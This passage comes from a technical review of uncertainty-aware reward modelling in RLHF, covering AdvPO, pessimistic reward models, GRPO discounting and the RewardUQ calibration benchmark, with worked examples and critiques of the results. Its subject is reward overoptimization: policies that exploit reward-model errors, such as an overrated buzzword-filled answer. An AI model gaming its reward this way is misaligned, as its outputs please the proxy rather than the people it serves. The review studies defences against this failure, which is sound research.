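Banerjee and Gopalan prove, for a simplified version of the constraint, that the variance-aware policy is less likely than an ordinary one to end up worse than the starting policy. To test the method, they trained ten linear reward heads on one frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The policy was GPT-2, which continued the openings of film reviews with at most ten tokens. They used each head to train four variance-aware policies and four ordinary PPO policies, and adjusted the penalties so that both groups ended at the same KL divergence. They then scored the results with an 8-billion-parameter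 reward model.

| Policies | Mean score | Variance between policies |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.19 | 0.002 |
| Variance-aware, 40 policies | 0.22 | 0.012 |
| Ordinary PPO, 40 policies | 0.34 | 0.06 |

The variance-aware policies were more consistent but improved only a fifth as much as the ordinary ones. If the scores are roughly normal, about 39 per cent of the variance-aware policies fell below the starting policy's mean, against 27 per cent of the ordinary ones, whereas the theorem predicts the opposite. The ordinary penalty was therefore the better choice here at equal KL divergence. Ordinary PPO improved the average score, so there may have been little overoptimization to prevent.

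### One adversary for the whole policy

A penalty on each response assumes that every response meets its own worst case. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, argue that this is too pessimistic, because all the rewards depend on the same weights. They measure the uncertainty of a response with last-layer features e as

b√(eᵀM⁻¹e), where M = λI + (sum of eeᵀ over all training responses),

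and b sets the size of the confidence region around the trained weights. M adds up the features of individual responses, whereas the Laplace posterior for a linear head uses the differences within each pair. A feature that both responses in every pair share therefore counts as well known, although the comparisons never test it. This makes the measure better suited to detecting unfamiliar responses than to showing what the comparisons have determined.

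Their method, Adversarial Policy Optimization (AdvPO), lets the adversary choose one set of reward weights for all responses. The adversary tries to minimize the policy's average reward relative to that of some reference responses, such as good answers written by people. If g is the difference between the policy's average features and those of the references, the resulting penalty on the average reward is

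b√(gᵀM⁻¹g).

Suppose M is the identity matrix, b is 1 and the reference features average to zero. Half the policy's responses have features (1, 0) and half have (0, 1). Separate penalties would be 1 for each response, but the joint penalty is 0.71, because no single error in the weights can overrate both kinds by the full amount. The joint penalty also depends on how often the policy writes each kind of response. If a policy starts writing lists for every prompt, its average features move, but the penalty for that change would still be small if the training data contained many lists.

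Zhang and colleagues first used a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model, with 7-billion-parameter proxies and policies. Under ordinary PPO the gold reward eventually fell, while AdvPO kept it high at a small KL divergence. The uncertainty rose with the gap between proxy and gold reward. The uncertainty from an ensemble of three 7-billion-parameter models tracked the gap about as well. With three 3-billion-parameter models the correlation was much weaker, and on the summarization data it was negative. KL divergence also rises during training, so a correlation across training steps doesn't show that the uncertainty is a better warning than KL.

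They then trained on human preferences and had GPT-4 and human annotators compare the resulting policies. The table shows how often AdvPO won and lost. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| AdvPO compared with | Assistant: wins | Assistant: losses | Summaries: wins | Summaries: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0% | 20.0% | 75% | 18% |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5% | 25.0% | 55% | 39% |
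| Same uncertainty, separate penalties | 36.0% | 24.5% | 67% | 30% |
| Three 7B models, separate penalties | 29.3% | 21.9% | 60% | 33% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5% | 30.5% | 74% | 17% |

Much of the large lead on summaries seems to come from the reference responses. Without them, AdvPO lost to the full method by about as much as PPO did. The lead shrinks to 16 points against PPO with the same references, which is the fairer baseline. The whole-number percentages suggest about 100 comparisons, which would give that lead a standard error of about 10 points. Separate penalties also beat PPO, by 33.5 to 27.0 per cent on the assistant task and by 50 to 30 per cent on summaries.

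### Caution in best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, the number of draws controls the KL divergence, so drawing fewer responses acts like a stronger KL penalty. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) drew up to 512 responses per problem from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, used a public reward model to select one, and checked whether its answer was correct.

Yu and colleagues estimate uncertainty with a second network, trained to reproduce the reward model's internal features on the policy's own responses to the training problems of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The second network's prediction error should be larger on responses unlike these. Their method, which they call caution, penalizes such errors, while "curiosity" methods in reinforcement learning reward them to encourage exploration. The table gives accuracy at the best n for each rule and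 at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K: best n | GSM8K: 512 | MATH-500: best n | MATH-500: 512 | BIG-Bench Hard: best n | BIG-Bench Hard: 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Reward with penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty beat the plain reward by 3.3 points even when each used the number of responses that worked best for it, so the plain reward could not have matched this gain by drawing fewer responses. This is the clearest evidence that a penalty can achieve more than limiting KL divergence. On the two harder benchmarks, the best rule was to choose the most typical response without using the reward, so the gain there came from discarding a bad reward model rather than correcting it.

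Part of the improvement comes from filtering out badly formatted responses. The prompts asked for the final answer in a fixed format, and Yu and colleagues note that the penalty alone filters out responses that don't follow that format. In one example, the reward model ranked a wrong, badly formatted answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. A short program could check the format too. Applying the plain reward only to correctly formatted responses would show how much the penalty contributes beyond filtering by format.

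The size of the prediction error also depends on how the second network is built. Networks with the reward model's full architecture reproduced its features about twice as accurately as simplified networks, but using them gave an accuracy of 78 to 80 per cent at n = 512, compared with 81 to 82 per cent for the simplified ones. Yu and colleagues explain that a network can also become too good at reproducing unfamiliar features. When the second network learned to reproduce a random network's outputs instead of the reward model's features, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9 per cent. The prediction error can therefore be useful for ranking responses, but it has no fixed relation to the error in the reward.

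### Pessimism without a KL penalty

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, lower the reward without explicitly estimating uncertainty. After ordinary training, they fine-tune the reward model to score its own best-of-n selections low relative to reference responses, while still predicting the human comparisons. A response keeps a high reward only if lowering that reward would conflict with the comparisons. The fine-tuning resembles AdvPO's adversary, but it can change the whole network, and it is limited by a penalty for fitting the comparisons worse rather than by a fixed region.

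When summarizing Reddit posts, best-of-n selection with the pessimistic model produced summaries that beat human-written ones in 39.2 per cent of comparisons, against 32.0 per cent with the ordinary model. The researchers then ran PPO on the pessimistic reward with no KL penalty. The policy moved far from the original data but generally matched or beat several regularized methods, including DPO. A large KL divergence therefore does not always indicate overoptimization, and a strong KL penalty would have excluded this policy. However, the theoretical guarantee covers only policies whose responses are represented in the dataset, and summarizing posts is a narrow task.

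### Discounting uncertain advantages in GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward, as Dr. GRPO does, and then dividing by the group's standard deviation. One overrated response can therefore distort the advantages of the whole group. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* with four answers to a request for a brief tip. A good, concise answer receives a reward of 8, and a bad, long one full of buzzwords receives 20. The mean reward is 9, so the concise answer gets an advantage of −0.15 and the long one gets 1.66.

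Their reward model learns from numerical ratings and predicts a set of quantiles for each response. The median serves as the reward. To measure uncertainty, the method takes the narrowest interval that spans a given number of neighbouring quantiles, and uses held-out ratings to choose the number that makes the intervals contain 90 per cent of ratings. It then converts the interval's width into a noise variance, nᵢ for response i. Subtracting the group's average noise variance from the variance of its rewards leaves the signal variance s², and the new advantage is

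s²/(s² + nᵢ) × (rᵢ − μ)/s.

The first factor is the same ratio of true variance to total variance that shrank the two scores in the first worked example of Bayesian updating. It moves every uncertain reward towards the group mean, which raises rewards below the mean and lowers those above it, so the method discounts uncertain rewards without being pessimistic. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) also down-weights uncertain rewards, based on both the model's uncertainty and inconsistency among annotators.

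Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the buzzword answer and 4 for each of the others. The average noise variance is 28, and subtracting it from the group's reward variance of 44 leaves a signal variance of 16. The buzzword answer's advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.38, but the good answer's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to −0.20. The good answer's advantage remains negative because the formula still uses the unweighted mean, which includes the buzzword answer's overrated reward of 20.

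The conversion from interval width to variance also seems to contain an error. It divides the full width of the 90 per cent interval by 1.645, but for a normal distribution, 1.645 standard deviations is only half that width. This makes the noise variance four times too large. If the true noise variance exceeds a quarter of the group's variance, the calculated signal variance drops to almost zero, and the policy learns almost nothing from that prompt.

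Pan and colleagues tested the reward model on three datasets. For each method, they kept the half of the test responses with the lowest uncertainty and measured how much of the variation in ratings the method's predictions explained.

| Dataset | No uncertainty estimate, random half | Deep ensemble | Best earlier method | Quantile model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.395 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
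| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.632 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.881 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

The quantile model did best on all three, but each method made its own predictions, so its lead could come from more accurate rewards as well as better uncertainty estimates. In the abstract, Pan and colleagues claim less reward hacking and better alignment after training, but their experiments cover only offline prediction. They leave broader tests of online RLHF to future work and acknowledge that a severe shift in the responses during training could make the intervals unreliable.

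### Good answers that look unfamiliar

With a normal posterior, a response whose variance is larger by v needs an estimated reward higher by v/(2β) to score equally after the penalty. At β = 0.1 and v = 1, that is 5 points. In the tenancy example, the right and wrong answers about Maltese law may be equally unfamiliar, so the penalty would be the same for both and wouldn't help to choose the right one. A vague suggestion to consult a lawyer is familiar, so it is penalised less than either. On unfamiliar prompts, pessimism can therefore make a policy's responses more generic without making them more accurate.

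Yu and colleagues' theoretical result doesn't address this problem, because it assumes that the true reward doesn't depend on any unfamiliar feature. Under that assumption, an unfamiliar feature can never make a response better, so penalizing it does no harm.

Miscalibration makes the penalty harder to control. If the estimated variance is four times too large, a 5-point penalty becomes 20 points. Hahami and colleagues suggest that the freely chosen λ in earlier work may have compensated for such errors, and that calibration becomes essential once β determines the penalty. A developer can tune λ to correct variance estimates that are all off by the same factor, but needs a trusted way to judge the optimized responses. A correction that works for ordinary responses may also be wrong for those the policy discovers later.

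### Errors the model is confident about

The adversary in the effective-reward formula can only reweight rewards to which the model assigns some probability. If all ten ensemble members score a response at 2, the effective reward is 2 for every β, even if the true quality is −1. Such a response becomes more likely to win when the penalty lowers the scores of overrated competitors on which the members disagree.

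Even rare responses that the reward model confidently overrates matter under strong optimization. Suppose one response in 10,000 is confidently overrated by enough to beat every ordinary response. The chance of finding at least one is 0.6 per cent in 64 draws and 71 per cent in 12,500. An uncertainty penalty that catches nearly all overrated responses can therefore work well in a test with mild optimization and still fail in a longer search. A KL penalty limits how far the policy can move towards such responses whether or not the reward model is uncertain about them. This may be why Coste and colleagues still needed a small KL penalty with their pessimistic ensembles.

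## The RewardUQ comparison of methods on accuracy and calibration

An uncertainty penalty depends on the quality of the uncertainty estimate, and most of the experiments so far tested one or two methods, each with its own data and base model. For *RewardUQ*, researchers at ETH Zurich trained four kinds of uncertainty-aware reward model under one procedure and tested them all on RewardBench. No method was best in every case, and the choice of starting model affected the results more than the choice of method. However, the score used to rank the methods depends heavily on accuracy, so the results are weaker evidence about the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

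### Four designs under one procedure

Each design assigns each response a reward and a standard deviation u. The interval around the reward extends a fixed multiple of u in both directions.

| Design | Source of the spread | What training changes | Largest base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head ensemble | 20 small networks on shared features | The heads | 32 billion |
| Adapter ensemble | 8 low-rank adapters, each with a linear head | Adapters and heads | 4 billion |
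| Dropout | 20 random masks on one policy | The whole policy | 4 billion |
| Bayesian linear head | Laplace posterior over one layer | That layer | 32 billion |

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero at each step, so that the network doesn't rely too much on any of them. If a developer leaves it switched on after training, each random choice of zeros, called a mask, produces a slightly different prediction, and the spread of these predictions serves as the uncertainty. The researchers applied dropout just before the final layer of a policy trained with DPO. Such a policy has an implicit reward, which follows from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty:

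r = β log(new probability / original probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term cancels when two responses answer the same prompt.

Dropout needs only one trained model, but the spread of its predictions does not depend directly on the amount of data. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, and dropout removes each term with probability p and scales up the others to compensate. The variance is then p/(1 − p) times the sum of the squared terms, or one-ninth of that sum if p = 0.1. Training on ten comparisons or ten million would therefore produce the same spread if it led to the same weights. The variance of a Bayesian linear head, by contrast, shrinks as comparisons accumulate. The researchers tried dropout rates of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1.

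RewardUQ used three public datasets for training: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), a Skywork dataset (77,000), and the Tulu 3 preference mixture (273,000). The base models were Qwen 3 general language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models are Qwen 3 models that Skywork had already trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs.

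### Confident and unconfident predictions

A prediction is true if the preferred response gets the higher reward, and false otherwise. It is confident if the intervals around the two rewards don't overlap. For example, if a model scores two responses at 2 and 1, intervals of ±0.3 make the prediction confident, and intervals of ±1 make it unconfident.

The ranking score rewards confident true predictions and penalizes confident false ones:

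CT/(T + αF) − CF/(F + αT).

T and F are the numbers of true and false predictions, and CT and CF are the numbers of confident true and confident false predictions. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets how much accuracy matters. At α = 0, the score is the share of true predictions that are confident minus the share of false predictions that are confident, regardless of accuracy. At α = 1, it is the number of confident true predictions minus the number of confident false ones, divided by the total number of predictions. The researchers chose α = 0.2. The table shows the score for five invented models on 1,000 comparisons.

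| Accuracy and intervals | Confident true | Unconfident true | Confident false | Unconfident false | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, informative | 480 | 320 | 30 | 170 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| 80%, zero width | 800 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 90%, informative | 540 | 360 | 15 | 85 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 90%, zero width | 900 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
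| 90%, very wide | 0 | 900 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The informative intervals make 60 per cent of the true predictions confident but only 15 per cent of the false ones. At 80 per cent accuracy, they raise the ranking score at α = 0.2 from 0.40 to 0.49, but at 90 per cent accuracy they lower it from 0.62 to 0.53. The effect reverses at about 86 per cent accuracy, which good reward models exceed on RewardBench. An accurate model whose predictions are all confident can therefore score higher than an equally accurate one whose false predictions are mostly not confident.

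### The calibration of upper and lower bounds

The reward intervals also bound the preference probability. The lower bound on the chance that A beats B is σ(lowest r(A) − highest r(B)), and the upper bound is σ(highest r(A) − lowest r(B)). If A has a reward of 2 and B has a reward of 1, each with an interval of ±0.3, the predicted chance that A beats B is 73 per cent, with bounds of 60 and 83 per cent. A prediction is confident exactly when the lower bound for the favoured response is above 50 per cent.

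The expected bound calibration error is like the ordinary expected calibration error but counts only violations of the bounds. The calculation groups comparisons into bins by their lower bound. Each bin's error is the amount, if any, by which its average lower bound exceeds the observed win frequency, and the total is the average of these errors weighted by bin size. For example, if the lower bounds in a bin average 60 per cent, the error is 0.05 when the responses win 55 per cent of the time and zero when they win 75 per cent. The upper bounds give the same total error because the calculation includes every comparison in both orders.

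Very wide intervals pass this test. With intervals of ±5 in the same example, the bounds are 0.01 and 99.998 per cent. Almost any observed frequency would fall within them, but they are too wide to show which response is better. The ranking score penalises such intervals, since a model that is never confident scores zero.

To choose each method's settings, the researchers discarded any with a calibration error above 0.05 or a bound error above 0.01 on UltraFeedback's validation data, then took those with the highest ranking score. Intervals of zero width can also pass these limits. Their bounds equal the prediction, and every overestimate in one order of the pair is an underestimate in the other, so the bound error is exactly half the ordinary calibration error. A model with a calibration error below 0.02 would therefore pass both limits without any intervals.

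### What the researchers found

The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the head ensemble beat it on UltraFeedback, and the researchers don't recommend one method over the others. Tuning may explain part of the ensemble's advantage on UltraFeedback, because the researchers chose all the hyperparameters on that dataset and reused them for the other two. They tried 27 combinations for the head ensemble and 9 for the Bayesian head, so the ensemble's hyperparameters could fit UltraFeedback more closely and work less well on other data. For most of the models, the selected learning rate was the highest one tried, which suggests that a wider search could change the ranking of the methods.

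The starting model had a clearer effect. Models that started from Skywork-Reward-V2 were more accurate than those that started from Qwen 3, and made more predictions that were both confident and correct. The Bayesian head and the head ensemble gained the most because they can't change the features they receive. When they started from Qwen 3, they did worse than the adapter ensemble and dropout, which can change them. Most earlier work on reward uncertainty started from general models, and *RewardUQ* concludes that much of it would have benefited from a better starting model.

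This advice is sound for accuracy, but its effect on uncertainty is harder to judge. Skywork's 26 million pairs, about 420 times as many as UltraFeedback contains, shape the features without entering the posterior of the Bayesian head. Heads built on the same reward-trained network also share its mistakes, which their disagreement can't reveal. A more accurate starting model would also raise the ranking score even if the intervals were no more informative, as the first and third rows of the invented table show. Reporting the score at α = 0 would remove this effect.

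Larger models brought diminishing gains in the ranking score, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. The appendix describes a milder pattern: the rate of confident errors fell with size, but more slowly than the rate of confident correct predictions rose. A larger model can make fewer confident errors in total while being confident about a larger share of its errors. For example, if accuracy rose from 80 to 90 per cent while confident errors fell from 30 to 20 per thousand comparisons, confident errors would go from 15 to 20 per cent of all errors.

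Calibration was acceptable in almost every setting. The ordinary calibration error was typically below 0.10 and the bound error below 0.04, although the head ensemble's bound error rose sharply on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, which the researchers suspect was due to overfitting. The smallest models mostly predicted probabilities near 50 per cent and were slightly overconfident when their predictions were further from it. An ordinary error of 0.10 is reasonably good compared with the results in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), which reports 0.27 on RewardBench for a general 32-billion-parameter model and 0.05 for its own best reward model, though it measured the error on three grades of quality. The bound errors are less impressive, because a model with an ordinary error of 0.08 and zero-width intervals would also have a bound error of 0.04.

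### Intervals of different kinds

The methods also used different multiples of the standard deviation, with 2 for the head ensemble and dropout and 0.5 for the Bayesian linear head. If two responses have the same standard deviation u and independent errors, the gap between their rewards has a standard deviation of 1.41u. With a multiple of 2, the intervals separate when the gap exceeds 4u, which is 2.8 of the gap's standard deviations. With a multiple of 0.5, they separate when it exceeds u, which is 0.7 of them. If the errors were normal, the chance that the ranking is right would be 99.8 per cent at the first threshold and 76 per cent at the second.

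The Bayesian head's standard deviations are also too small where data are plentiful. Its simplified Hessian omits the factor p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25, so in well-covered directions the standard deviation is at most half of what the full Laplace approximation would give. An interval of 0.5 standard deviations is then at most a quarter of the full Laplace standard deviation. Narrow intervals can raise an accurate model's ranking score, so they may explain some of the Bayesian head's lead.

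In poorly covered directions, the published formulas instead overstate uncertainty. Training minimizes the average loss per comparison plus λ/2 times the squared length of the weight vector, which for n comparisons amounts to a prior precision of nλ. The Hessian used to estimate uncertainty adds only λ. With 62,000 comparisons and λ = 0.01, one of the selected values, training implies a prior standard deviation of 0.04, but the uncertainty estimate uses 10.

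All four methods compute a separate interval for each response's reward, so uncertainty about an offset common to both rewards can make the intervals overlap even when the model gives one response a high probability of being better. The Bayesian head could have used the variance of the difference between the two rewards instead.

### What the design leaves out

The comparison includes no method whose variance depends on distance from the training data. An exact Gaussian process would have been too large, but the random-feature layer that Xu and colleagues used for routing would have been feasible. The researchers also excluded models that predict a mean and a variance, because they assumed that the reward itself is fixed and only the choice between responses is noisy. Fang and colleagues later reported that their anchored version of such a model was better calibrated on RewardBench than Bradley–Terry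 models, but they didn't compare it with ensembles or a Laplace posterior.

RewardBench provides one label per pair, so the true preference probability is unknown, and scoring against that label can penalize a perfect model. Suppose people prefer one café name to another 52 per cent of the time, and a model has learned this from so many comparisons that its rewards differ by 0.08 with intervals of ±0.01. The prediction is confident, and it would be scored as a confident error on 48 per cent of new labels. The problem is smaller on RewardBench because one response is usually clearly better, but for the same reason the benchmark can't show whether a method separates disagreement among people from lack of data.

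Repeated labels allow a better test. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) used image datasets in which many people had labelled each picture, and treated the distribution of labels as the truth. This let them measure regret, the part of a model's expected loss that a perfect model would avoid. A model that gives the café name 52 per cent has an expected log loss of 0.69, but its regret is zero because a perfect model would have the same loss. A model that gives the correct tenancy answer 50 per cent also has a loss of 0.69, but all of it is regret. Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen methods by how well their epistemic uncertainty identified regret. This ranking differed greatly from those for detecting unfamiliar inputs and for active learning, and some methods were near the top on one test and near the bottom on another. If reward models behave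 similarly, we can't use a single ranking to decide which method suits a penalty, a router or the choice of comparisons.

The researchers trained no policies against their reward models, so that they could assess the quality of the estimates separately from the many other influences on a reinforcement-learning run. No test response therefore came from a search for high rewards, and the results don't show whether any of the four intervals would widen on responses found by such a search.

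### Later evidence from 2026

Pan and colleagues later found, in agreement with *RewardUQ*, that the existing methods were inconsistent across datasets and measures. In the half of PKU-SafeRLHF with the lowest uncertainty, for example, the ensemble explained slightly more of the variation in ratings than dropout but had a larger squared error, 0.110 against 0.073. On UltraFeedback, dropout's squared error was twice the ensemble's. They list a Bayesian last layer, the method that led in the ETH Zurich comparison, among their baselines but report no results for it.

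*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* compares a new method with four common ones, including ensembles, dropout and a Laplace approximation, on simulated control tasks. The new method finds the few directions in which the network's weights changed most during initial training and keeps a normal posterior only over movements in those directions. It updates the posterior after each comparison with an extended Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. It was at least as well calibrated as the other four methods and ran much faster. Nobody has yet shown that these results carry over to language-model rewards.

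Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, examined ordinary reward models on RewardBench 2, where a model must pick the best of four responses. Better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate, but the relationship was imperfect, which supports measuring calibration separately from accuracy. It was weakest for mathematics and precise instructions, perhaps because one small mistake there can make an otherwise good answer wrong. Thies and colleagues leave open how poor calibration affects later training.

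The most direct evidence about practical use comes from the ETH Zurich group's own *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026). For each prompt, 30 language models wrote responses, and an ensemble of small heads chose which two to compare. A language-model judge supplied the labels, and the researchers then trained a new reward model and, separately, a DPO policy on the data. The table shows the gains over the untrained base model for five ways of choosing pairs.

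| Rule for choosing pairs | Reward model, RewardBench 2 | Policy, average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| Greatest uncertainty | +0.297 | +0.016 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.224 | +0.023 |
| Largest plausible quality gap | +0.339 | +0.120 |
| Judge scores all 30, best against worst | +0.318 | +0.111 |

The researchers treat differences below 0.02 on RewardBench 2 and 0.008 on the policy benchmarks as insignificant. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pairs didn't improve the reward model over random choice, and it made the policy worse. Double Thompson sampling, the best algorithm in Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiment, did worse than random choice on both measures. Melikidze and colleagues explain that the algorithm pairs two strong answers, and the new model learns little from them because they differ little in quality.

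The rule that did best on RewardBench 2 picks the pair with the largest difference between the upper bound of one reward and the lower bound of the other, so it favors a large estimated gap as well as large uncertainty. Most of the benefit could come from the gap, because comparing the best response with the worst did almost as well without any uncertainty estimate. However, finding the best and worst responses requires a judge to score all 30, while the interval rule needs labels for only two. Testing a rule that picks the pair with the largest gap in the ensemble's average rewards would show how much the intervals add.
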